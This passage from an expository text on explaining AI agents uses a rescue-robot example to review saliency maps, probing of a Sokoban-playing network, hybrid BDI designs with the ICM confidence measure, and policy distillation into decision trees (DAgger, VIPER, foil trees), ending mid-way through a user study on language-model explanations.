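### Plausible sentences and saliency maps

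A program could avoid these difficulties by writing explanations without examining the network. Given only the floor plan and the move, it could write "I went east because the east room is unexplored" for any engineer agent, however that agent chose the move. The room may be unexplored, but the explanation is unfaithful if that isn't why the agent went east. A developer can test a BDI engineer's explanation by deleting the belief it cites and seeing whether the move changes. The simplest comparable test for a network is to change the input.

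Saliency maps apply this idea to images. In one common method, a program blurs a small region of the image and measures how much the network's outputs change:

saliency of region i = size of the difference between f(x) and f(xᵢ)

Here x is the original image, xᵢ is the image with region i blurred, and f gives the network's score for each action. The program repeats this for every region and colours the ones with high values, which produces a heat map of the inputs that most affect the output. Other methods mask whole objects or calculate the effect of a tiny change in each pixel.

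The map might highlight the doorway to the east on the engineer's camera image. The medic would learn that the doorway mattered but would have to supply the reason, because the map could be the same whether the engineer was looking for unexplored rooms or heading for a second pile of rubble.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how researchers had been supplying such reasons. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about agents trained by reinforcement learning. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. Some were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

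Atrey and colleagues then tested three of their own explanations on agents trained to play Atari games. They did this by changing the state of the game itself, so the agent always saw a picture the game could have produced.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known claim is that trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this claim by moving the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

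In *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies to avoid, the saliency map often marked the displayed score as brightly as the agent's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's performance suffered to varying degrees, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed.

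They also thought that enemies in *Amidar* became brighter on the map as they came closer, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were only weakly related, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on the map.

These results are evidence against people's interpretations of saliency maps more than against the maps themselves. Changing the score did harm the agent's play, so the map correctly showed that the score mattered. In *Breakout*, the researchers measured brightness but not where the agent sent the ball, so we still don't know whether it aimed at tunnels. They used only two games and one type of agent. But the explanations that failed were short, sensible sentences of the kind a teammate would be given and could not check.

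Later work has not made saliency maps look more suitable for teammates. Sreedharan and colleagues report from their user study that highlighting visual features may not clear up a person's confusion about why an action failed. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier research on image networks that a method must respond to what the network has learned, not just produce a plausible picture. Researchers studying whether a game-playing agent plans ahead looked inside the network instead of using saliency maps, because reading the maps can be subjective.

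### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the contrast with symbolic agents can be exaggerated. It studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Nobody gave it a planning procedure or a model of what its moves would do.

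Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stored a plan square by square. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

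To test whether the arrows had any influence, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never", and added an arrow at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained probes.

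| Edited route | Kind of probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Untrained | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Untrained | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

So the network had something very like a stored plan, and changing it changed what the agent did. This largely supplies two of the five inputs, the plan and the causal link.

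The results are more mixed on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe to predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the network with this probe changed the agent's action as intended in about half of cases, or 82.5 per cent if any workable alternative direction counted as a success. A second probe, for the next box the agent would deal with, also predicted fairly well, but edits with it worked only 5.5 per cent of the time. An explanation based on the second probe would usually have been right about the next box but probably wrong about why the agent chose it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar case in language models, where some probes scored fairly well although the researchers thought planning unlikely.

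The plan is also less firm than a BDI agent's intention. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This helps the network solve puzzles, but a teammate would need to be told that the plan had changed.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then studied the network without probes. They inspected by hand all 96 channels that make up its memory, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. Twenty channels recorded the future paths of boxes and ten the path of the agent, each for a particular direction. Another 29 combined several directions, and 21 had no meaning that the team could identify. Editing the channels for the agent's path worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on the earlier probe, which had also picked up channels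 that merely varied with the plan.

This level of detail shows what a faithful answer to "why this route and not that one?" would look like. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, and it does tend to prefer short routes. The network extends its paths a few squares at a time from both ends, and a short path usually joins up first, but the strength of a path in the channels does not reflect its length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The explanation "I chose this route because it was shorter" would therefore usually describe the route correctly, but not what the network computed. If two routes are equally good, the only reason for the choice is that the connections for one direction are slightly stronger.

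If the engineer had such a network, a program could draw its planned path on the medic's map to show her whether it was coming back for the rubble. That may be most of what she needs. The program could also help explain some odd behaviour. In the 2024 study, the Sokoban agent sometimes walked in circles, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it did so. An onlooker might think the agent was lost, but it would be closer to the truth to say it was still working out the route.

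But the arrows show where the engineer will go without showing why. Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case. It has one player and a fully visible board, and the network's layers line up with that board, so the researchers knew where to look and had a good idea of what to look for. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Researchers have begun to probe driving networks for their own plans and for their predictions about surrounding vehicles, as in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). This is closer to teamwork, where the engineer's plan must account for the medic's.

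### Who chooses the labels

One could also object that the symbolic agent never had meaningful words of its own. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who name a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then believe it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone would still be convinced.

The same applies to the engineer's beliefs. If a programmer renames the entry `unexplored(east)` to `G0034` throughout the program, the engineer behaves exactly as before, but its explanation becomes "because G0034". A misleading label can do more harm than a meaningless one. Suppose the program adds `unexplored(east)` whenever the east door is shut. If the medic searches the room and closes the door behind her, the engineer then goes east and reports, from an accurate trace, that the room is unexplored. The trace guarantees that this entry led to the action, but not that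 the entry's name describes it correctly.

This objection is sound, and it narrows the difference between the two kinds of agent, because both need a person to attach words to their internal states. The Sokoban researchers arguably tested their labels more thoroughly than most programmers test theirs, by intervening on 10,000 moves. But the symbolic agent's labels are easier to inspect and repair. The condition that adds `unexplored(east)` is written down, so a programmer who hears the medic's complaint can find the line about the door and correct it. Researchers discover the label for a network's channel by studying one trained network, and they have to check it again after retraining. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the check on four more Sokoban networks with an automatic labelling method, and found the same kinds of channel.

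### Treating the engineer as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would question the search for stored beliefs. His "intentional stance" treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts its behaviour from that. In his view, if the predictions are reliably good, the system really has those beliefs, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them one by one. He gave the example of a chess program that, according to a rival's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, although nothing of the kind was written in its code.

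The medic will probably talk about the engineer in this way whatever its developers advise. "It wants to explore everything first" is short, is in her own words and lets her predict what the engineer will do. She can also find out if it is wrong, which she cannot do with the claim about the diver. If prediction were all she needed, a description that kept giving correct predictions would be good enough, whether or not the network had a matching state.

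The problem is how she arrives at the description. When the engineer steps east, "it wants to explore" and "it wants to clear the next pile" fit equally well. The next move might show which is right, but she asked for an explanation because she did not want to wait for it. A description that has worked so far may also fail in a new situation, where the choice between a reward of 8 and one of −1,000 begins to matter. The method also assumes that the agent is roughly rational, so it helps little when a network breaks a tie through a quirk of its connections. Dennett accepted that for some purposes one has to look at how a system is built.

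The medic also needs to be able to correct the engineer. When she tells a BDI engineer that she has already searched the east room, her message removes the belief that was sending it there. If the engineer is a trained network, and "it believes the east room is unexplored" is only her summary of how it behaves, there is no stored belief for her message to remove. The engineer will keep going east unless training has taught it to respond to such messages.

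## Explaining learned perception in an agent that decides by symbols

The medic could correct the engineer again if its developers used the neural network only to label camera images, and left the decisions to a BDI program that stored the labels as beliefs. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019), a catalogue of ways to combine learning with reasoning, writes such a system as a chain:

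data → ML → sym → KR → sym

The machine-learning component (ML) turns data into symbols, and a reasoning component (KR, for knowledge representation) derives further symbols from them. In the catalogue, the reasoning component is used to explain the machine-learning component's output. In the engineer, it would also choose the actions.

Suppose the camera network labels a shape in the corner as a victim, and the label enters the BDI program as a new belief. As with the robots in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a new belief can trigger a plan if the plan's condition also holds. Here the plan might be to call the medic if the way to the victim is clear. Like any BDI agent, the program can explain the call from its trace: "I am calling you because there is a victim in this room and the way is clear." If the medic arrives and finds a coat, she can say so, and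 the program deletes the belief.

She may then ask how the engineer could mistake a coat for a victim. The trace doesn't show how, because the belief came from a neural network. The learned part therefore needs its own explanation method.

### The PeCoX framework

Neerincx and his colleagues based their 2018 framework, PeCoX ("perceptual-cognitive explanation"), on this division. It covers three phases of explanation: generation, communication and reception.

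In the first phase, the perceptual part of the agent supplies a confidence figure for a single output of the network and a foil, which is the alternative that users tend to have in mind. The program learns from users' feedback which foil to use, then contrasts the output with it using a simple local model such as a decision tree, a technique that the next section covers. The cognitive part selects beliefs and goals from the BDI program, along with simulated emotions. For example, a health assistant might say that it hopes the user will eat vegetables every day, because it wants the user to live healthily and thinks the user currently eats too few.

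The emotions are values that the program computes from how an event affects its goals. They can make a message sound more natural, and they also help the program choose what to leave out. If the message mentions only one goal, a good candidate is the goal that counted most in computing how desirable the event was.

The second phase determines the content and form of the message. Ontologies, which are formal lists of concepts and the relations between them, give the program and its users a common vocabulary. Design patterns, which are reusable templates for an exchange, specify what appears first and what the user can ask for next.

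The third phase concerns whether the person understands the result. Neerincx and his colleagues tried out parts of the framework in a system that helps children aged 8 to 14 manage type 1 diabetes. Adults preferred explanations that gave goals over those that gave beliefs, more strongly than the children did. So one trace may have to yield different sentences for different listeners. The team also acknowledged that the field had done very little research with people who need explanations while carrying out a real task.

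### Confidence from similar cases

The confidence figure comes from the Intuitive Confidence Measure (ICM). Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues developed it in *ICM* for operators who monitor a ship's dynamic positioning system, which uses thrusters to hold the ship in place. A neural network predicts how far the ship will drift in the next 15 minutes, and an assistant uses the prediction to advise operators whether they can leave their workstations. If the advice is wrong, people may die. Operators cannot judge from the network's average accuracy how much to trust the current prediction, and networks sometimes give a very high score to a wrong output.

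ICM treats the network as a black box and works in four steps:

1. It keeps a limited memory of past inputs, together with the correct answer for each, which someone established later.
2. When the network produces a new output, ICM measures the distance d between the new input and each stored one.
3. It turns each distance into a weight, which is 1 for an identical case and shrinks towards 0 as the cases grow less alike.
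4. It adds up the weights of the stored cases whose correct answer is the same as the new output, and divides by the sum of all the weights.

Let A(x) be the network's output for the new input x, and T(xᵢ) the correct answer for a stored input xᵢ. Then

C(x) = (sum of wᵢ over the cases with T(xᵢ) = A(x)) / (sum of wᵢ over all cases)

where wᵢ = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly the weights shrink. The result C(x) lies between 0 and 1.

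Suppose the engineer's network has just labelled the shape in the corner as a victim, its memory holds four cases, and σ is 1:

| Past case | Distance | What the network said | What was there | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Victim | Victim | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.0 | No victim | Victim | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Victim | No victim | 0.32 |
| 4 | 3.0 | No victim | No victim | 0.01 |

There was a victim in cases 1 and 2, so the confidence is (0.88 + 0.61) / (0.88 + 0.61 + 0.32 + 0.01) = 1.49 / 1.82, or about 0.82.

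Van der Waa and colleagues describe ICM as an estimate based on how well the network did on similar past cases. However, the formula doesn't use the network's outputs for the stored cases, so case 2 raises the confidence even though the network missed that victim. If ICM counted only the cases the network got right, which are 1 and 4, the confidence would drop to 0.49. The formula makes a separate prediction from the nearest known cases and measures how strongly that prediction agrees with the network's. This is still useful to the medic, but it may not show her that the network often fails in dusty rooms.

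A more serious problem is that the measure can give high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the nearest stored case is at distance 6 and had a victim, and the only other case is at distance 7 and had none. Both weights are tiny, but the formula divides the first by their sum, so the confidence is above 0.99. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018) write in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, a later paper on the measure, that the confidence will be "unknown or uniform" if there are no similar situations. The formula alone does not ensure this, so a developer would have to add a check on the distances.

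The choice of distance measure also matters. Straight-line distance between sensor readings is easy to explain, but it works badly for images, because two pictures of the same victim may differ in almost every pixel. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* that developers can train a second network to judge which images are alike, but users may then be unable to understand the confidence figure either. Developers would face this choice with the engineer's camera.

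On simulated ship data, ICM was more accurate than a rival method that trains a second model to predict whether the network is right, and it needed only about 20 stored cases. ICM succeeded in this test whenever it leaned towards "correct" for a right prediction or "incorrect" for a wrong one. Van der Waa and colleagues later put ICM's accuracy in the ship application at 87 per cent. This figure is hard to judge by itself because the network in the original test was right 96.59 per cent of the time, and on typical cases a measure that always leaned towards "correct" would have scored just as well.

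### Understanding a measure and preferring it

Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether ICM is intuitive by interviewing five maritime professionals with no background in machine learning. They explained three measures to each participant: ICM, the network's own output score, and the rival method with a second trained model. The participants rated their own understanding and then explained each measure in their own words. The interviewer and a machine-learning expert also rated how well the participants had understood each measure.

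All five participants believed they had at least a basic grasp of every measure. The raters mostly agreed about ICM, but not about the other two measures. Participants struggled with the idea that a model could store knowledge in parameters, and nearly all of them mistook the rival method for a mixture of ICM and a probability. Three of the five still tended to prefer the rival method. Two saw no use for any confidence measure because they thought an assistant should give correct predictions or none.

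The 2020 paper gives a somewhat different account of these interviews, in which the participants preferred the network's own score. They understood ICM but thought it too simple to be accurate, because estimating confidence is difficult in their work and they expected a good method to be complicated. But when they saw explanations of concrete situations, they preferred ICM's on average. The details are weak evidence, since there were only five participants and the two accounts disagree. The more useful finding is the gap between what people thought they understood and what they could explain, because it means a team cannot rely on its members to report that they have misunderstood an explanation.

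In a separate online survey, van der Waa and colleagues asked 40 people to imagine a self-driving car that advises them to switch on automatic mode. Participants considered past experience with the car more important than understanding how it computed its confidence. They also ranked a general summary of past experience above the same summary with an example of wrong advice. The researchers suspect confirmation bias and recommend giving people the contrary evidence anyway.

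The 2020 paper suggests explaining a single figure with a sentence that states the confidence, the number of similar past cases, and how many of them support the output. For the engineer, this would be: "I am 82 per cent confident that this is a victim, based on four similar cases. In two of them there was a victim, and in two there was not." This might confuse the medic, because the sentence leaves out the weights that explain how two cases out of four can give 82 per cent. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured whether people made better decisions with ICM.

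### One explainer for the whole robot

A proposed architecture for robots in hazardous environments applies the same division to a complete system. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, and learning is limited to functions such as image classification. All information in the system passes through a "Central Executive", which consists of the BDI agent and an explainer, so the explainer can draw on information from the other components as well as the agent's decisions. The proposal includes a worked example from a nuclear site.

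Because the decisions follow explicit plans, the explainer can also test an instruction without carrying it out. In the worked example, an inspector asks why the robot can't go to a waypoint. The explainer has the BDI agent try the instruction internally, and the plan fails because the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. The explainer reports this reason, along with its source, the robot's map. An inspector could check a list of safety rules this way before anyone connected the program to a robot.

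The agent needs a modified reasoning cycle for this, and the architecture has been designed but not yet built. The agent's answer also depends on the accuracy of the map. If a learned component had placed the drum on the map by mistake, the agent would explain its decision accurately but tell the inspector something false about the room.

### The argument for leaving learned parts unexplained

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue in *Explaining Explaining* that researchers should stop trying to explain learned components. They consider most machine-learning systems black boxes. Instead of explaining these systems, they write, explainable-AI research offers rationales that an algorithm composes after the system has produced its output. Such a rationale may not be the actual reason for the output, or even be causally connected to it. Studying what users want from explanations does not solve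 this problem as long as researchers remain committed to systems that cannot provide them.

Their remedy is to sort an agent's functions by whether people need them explained. People don't need to know how a robot keeps its balance on rough ground, so developers can use machine learning for that skill. They can also use it to recognize raw sensor input. But interpreting that input, making decisions and specifying actions should rest on explicit knowledge. *HARMONIC* (2024) describes a robot architecture along these lines. Its upper, "strategic" layer reasons with a world model of 9,000 concepts and a lexicon of about 25,000 word and phrase senses. Its lower, "tactical" layer controls the robot's movements and reflexes, such as avoiding collisions.

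In the demonstration by Nirenburg and colleagues, a man named Danny asks a simulated drone and ground vehicle to find the keys he has lost in his flat. The vehicle's plan for finding a lost object has three preconditions: it must have the object's type, its appearance and the place where someone last saw it. Danny's request gives only the type, so the vehicle asks him for the other two. Panels on the screen display this reasoning in English as it happens, so anyone reading them can see why the vehicle asked. When the vehicle finds the keys, it can describe their position to the drone as north of the couch and to Danny as behind the couch, because the robots use compass directions and most people do not.

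The demonstration shows that such agents can give reasons for their decisions, but it does not test whether the panels help anyone. The panels also omit everything learned, which according to Nirenburg and colleagues includes the robots' approach to searching a space. The strategic layer represents the flat's zones, but not how the robots manoeuvre through them. If the drone flew past the couch twice, Danny could not find out why from the panels. In a search-and-rescue team that would be a serious gap, because the medic's original question was about where the engineer had chosen to search.

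Nirenburg and colleagues fairly criticise after-the-fact rationales, such as the untested stories that researchers told about saliency maps. But they also claim that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". The Sokoban experiments make such a sweeping prediction hard to accept for neural networks in general. Editing the network's plan changed the agent's route, which is the causal connection that Nirenburg and colleagues find missing. Those experiments needed a convenient network and a great deal of work, so the advice from Nirenburg and colleagues may still be sensible for someone who has to build a dependable robot now.

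### Where the explanation stops

When the medic asks the divided engineer why it called her over to a coat, it can only answer, "I believed there was a victim, because the classifier labelled it as one." ICM can add that the label deserved 82 per cent confidence and show her the stored cases behind that figure. She may notice that one of them looks very like a coat. But the network did not use those cases to produce the label, so they faithfully explain the confidence figure but not the label itself. She still doesn't know whether the engineer will make the same mistake with other coats.

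A reasoner could try to fill the gap from general knowledge, but its explanation may not match what the network used. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* includes systems that use background knowledge to reconstruct an explanation of a learner's result. With this method, the engineer might say that it recognised a victim because victims are about the size of a person and often lie near walls. Those are good reasons, but the network may have responded to the colour of the cloth.

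Turning an output into a belief can also hide uncertainty. If the program stores "there is a victim in this room" whenever that label gets the highest score, the belief looks the same whether the score was far above the next highest or barely above it. The developers can avoid this by storing the confidence with the belief and writing plans that take it into account. A missing label is harder to make up for. If nobody trained the camera network to report a sagging ceiling, the BDI program cannot take the ceiling into account, even when the sag is plainly visible in the image, whereas a network that goes directly from image to action could learn to avoid it.

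In some hybrid agents, learning or reflexes also affect the decisions. Sado and colleagues mention one in which reactive exploration, which responds to the surroundings without a model of them, creates waypoints that a deliberative part uses to plan later movements. The deliberative part could explain its route between the waypoints but not why the waypoints are in those places. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites several attempts to build reinforcement learning into the BDI program itself. One uses Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action.

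If the engineer learned its choice between exploring and clearing rubble in this way, neither half of PeCoX would explain that choice. ICM requires past cases with known correct answers. Someone can check later whether a shape was a victim, but there is no such check for whether "go east" was the correct move. The BDI trace would record that the engineer preferred exploring because it had the higher learned value, and the medic would learn no more from that than from the table of probabilities.

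## Extracting rules from an agent's behaviour

The medic could not tell from the table of probabilities for one state whether the engineer was exploring or heading for a second pile of rubble. A record of the engineer's moves in thousands of other states would probably show which, because only an exploring engineer keeps walking away from rubble while rooms remain unexplored. The medic has no time to study such a record, but a developer can train a small, readable model to make the same moves, and a program can take its explanations from that model.

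Researchers call the readable model a surrogate and the training distillation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as finding the readable model g that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here h is the opaque network, L(g, h) measures how much the outputs of g and h differ, R(g) measures how complex g is, and λ sets the weight given to complexity.

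The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree for an exploring engineer might first check whether the room to the east is unexplored, then the room to the north, and so on. It would check for rubble only once there was nowhere left to explore.

Developers judge a surrogate mainly by its fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original agent choose the same action. Fidelity compares only the actions, not the processes that produced them, so it is different from faithfulness, although the two are easy to confuse.

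### Imitation with DAgger

The obvious way to train the tree is to record the network's moves and fit the tree to them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the tree can then perform badly when it acts by itself. Its first mistake takes it to a state the network never visited, where the record has no example to guide it, so it makes more mistakes. If the tree makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the states that the network visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, rather than the half a mistake one might expect.

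Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), adds the missing examples. For the engineer it would work like this:

1. Let the network control the engineer in simulation, and record each state with the action that the network chose.
2. Train a tree on the record.
3. Let the tree control the engineer, and collect the states it gets into.
4. Run the network on those states to find out what it would have done, and add the answers to the record.
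5. Train a new tree on the whole record and go back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

Let π̂ be the tree's policy. DAgger looks for the tree with the lowest average loss

average of ℓ(s, π̂) over the states s that π̂ itself reaches

In the simplest case, ℓ(s, π̂) is 1 if the tree and the network choose different actions in state s, and 0 if they agree. Plain imitation uses the same loss but averages it over the states the network reaches.

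A tree used only to explain the engineer never controls it, so the tree's mistakes cannot accumulate in this way. The extra examples may still be useful, because a jammed door or a call from the medic can push the real engineer off its normal route. But a tree of limited size then has to use some of its questions on states that the engineer rarely reaches.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger's simplest loss counts every disagreement equally, even though some mistakes cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a variant, VIPER, that takes the cost into account. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect if the engineer takes action a in state s and then follows the network's policy. Let V(s) be the same total when the network also chooses the first action. The loss is then

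ℓ(s, π̂) = V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))

which is the reward lost by following the tree for one step.

VIPER trains its trees with a standard program that does not use this loss. To steer the program towards the costly states, it first draws a new sample from the record, in which a state's chance of appearing is proportional to

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a

This is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Two invented states show the effect:

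| State | V(s) | Lowest Q(s, a) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corridors lead to the same room | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| The ceiling is about to fall | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The falling ceiling is 40 times as likely to appear in the sample, so the tree will probably get it right even if it confuses the corridors. For networks that output only probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as Q. The state in the engineer's table from the first section would get a weight of ln 0.90 − ln 0.01, or about 4.5, while a state with five equally probable actions would get 0.

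This produces much smaller trees. In the video game *Pong*, where 21 is a perfect score, Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER gives priority to the decisions that most affect the agent's reward, which suits building a controller better than explaining the agent to a teammate. The choice between the two corridors barely affects the engineer's reward, but it matters a great deal to a medic waiting in one of them.

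Even the smaller trees are too big to show to anyone in a hurry. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees up to 15 questions deep contained about 1,800 questions per agent. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always compute which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *ORCAID* (2026) instead fits compact rules to agents with continuous actions, though in one environment this took 30 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary decision tree. Another option is to keep the large tree and show the medic only the part that concerns what she asked, because a single move in a tree of depth 15 depends on at most 15 questions.

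### Foil trees

Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, avoid the large tree altogether and train a small one for each question. This is the technique that PeCoX uses for perception. The original method explains classifiers, but it could be applied to the medic's question about the rubble by treating each action as a class:

1. The program takes "go east" as the fact and "remove the rubble" as the foil.
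2. It generates states that resemble the current one, or picks them from a record, and runs the network on each.
3. It trains a tree to separate the states in which the network removes the rubble from all the others. States closer to the current one count for more.
4. It finds the leaf of the tree that the current state falls into, and the nearest leaf that predicts "remove the rubble".
5. It drops the conditions that both leaves share and puts the remaining ones into a sentence.

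For an exploring engineer, the tree might have three leaves:

| Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No rubble in this room | Something else |
| Rubble in this room, and a room is still unexplored | Something else (the current state) |
| Rubble in this room, and every room explored | Remove the rubble |

Both lower leaves require rubble in the room, so the program drops that condition. The answer is "I would have removed the rubble if every room had been explored." For an engineer on its way to a second pile, the answer might be "I would have removed the rubble if there had been no other pile to the east." The two engineers have the same table of probabilities for the current state, but the network makes different choices for them in neighbouring states.

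The contrast keeps these answers short. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that explaining why one thing happened rather than another is generally easier than giving a complete explanation of the event.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested foil trees on three standard data sets (iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease) with four kinds of classifier. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average. The trees' mean fidelity to the classifiers was 0.93 on the F₁ scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. For some diabetes cases, the method found no difference between fact and foil and so produced no explanation. The tests involved no users and no agents acting over time.

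In these tests the program chose the classifier's second most likely answer as the foil. That would not help the medic, because the engineer's second most probable action was to go north, but she wants to know about the rubble. She can name the foil herself, or the program can learn it from feedback, as in PeCoX. The nearest leaf can also be a poor choice if it covers only a few states or is often wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest searching for a more accurate leaf further away, although this makes the explanation longer.

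### From a decision path to a sentence

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to write the explanation. They first use DAgger to distil the agent's policy into a decision tree. When someone asks about an action, a program follows the tree from the top to the leaf for the current state and records the result of each test along the way, which gives the decision path. They give the language model this path, a description of the task and three worked examples. They also tell it that the features in the path are directly related to the agent's choice, and that the agent may not be acting optimally.

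Suppose the engineer walks east past the rubble. Shortened versions of the paths for the two behaviours might be:

| Behaviour | Decision path | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The north room is explored. The south room is explored. The east room is not explored. | "The engineer is going east to explore the room there. It seems to be exploring before it clears rubble." |
| Rescue | There is no rubble to the north. There is rubble two rooms to the east. | "The engineer is going east towards a pile of rubble, which it probably intends to remove." |

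The Search path includes no condition about the rubble in the current room, although the rubble is visible. Zhang and colleagues take such an omission as a sign that the engineer is interested in exploring. The language model therefore has to infer a purpose from a list of conditions, and real lists are messier than these examples. One list in their paper has 32 entries, most of which record that something is absent or that an agent is somewhere else. Only two record rubble that is present, and the sample explanation cites the nearer pile.

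To score such explanations, Zhang and colleagues needed agents whose true reasons they knew. They therefore took their annotated test data from heuristic policies, which follow hand-written rules, and withheld the rules from the explanation method. This made the scores meaningful, but it also made the task easier, because these agents had reasons that fit neatly into words such as "explored" and "rubble", which may not be true of a trained network.

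In the main comparison, GPT-4 received either the decision path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or neither. An expert scored 20 explanations for each combination of method, behaviour and type of state. In "ambiguous" states, the current action fits both Search and Rescue but the next action does not. In "short-term" states the agent is one step from its goal, and in "long-term" states it is further away.

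| What the language model had to identify | With the path | With sampled states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy: Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Strategy: Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Exact goal: Search, ambiguous | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact goal: Search, long-term | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Exact goal: Search, short-term | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Next action: Search, short-term | 80% | 45% | 50% |
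| Next action: Rescue, short-term | 40% | 75% | 65% |

The top row is the strongest result for the method. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to predict that any agent in a rescue task would follow Rescue, so it was right about the Rescue agents and wrong about every Search agent. Only adding the path corrected this. The medic could easily assume the same of an engineer, which is why its move puzzled her.

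The path was much less useful for identifying a Search agent's exact goal. GPT-4 might correctly write that the engineer was exploring but name the wrong room, which could send the medic to the wrong place.

The bottom row shows a different weakness. When a Rescue engineer is about to clear a pile, the path contains the conditions for clearing it but rarely anything about where to go afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest also giving the language model the current observation. As it stands, the method can explain a move well but leave the medic unable to plan around the next one. Each figure is based on 20 explanations, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gaps in the top and bottom rows are too wide to dismiss.

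The method also depends on how often the tree agrees with the agent. The tree chose the same action as the agent 83 per cent of the time for the Search engineer and 96 per cent for the Rescue engineer. The system gives an explanation only when the two agree, so the medic would get no answer for about one in six of the Search engineer's actions. These may well include the unusual ones she most wants to ask about.

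### What participants could predict and detect

Zhang and colleagues then ran a study with 29 participants, mostly university students. The participants watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next move, then received an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources: the path method, a language model that had seen only sampled states and actions, a template that listed the path, and a human expert.

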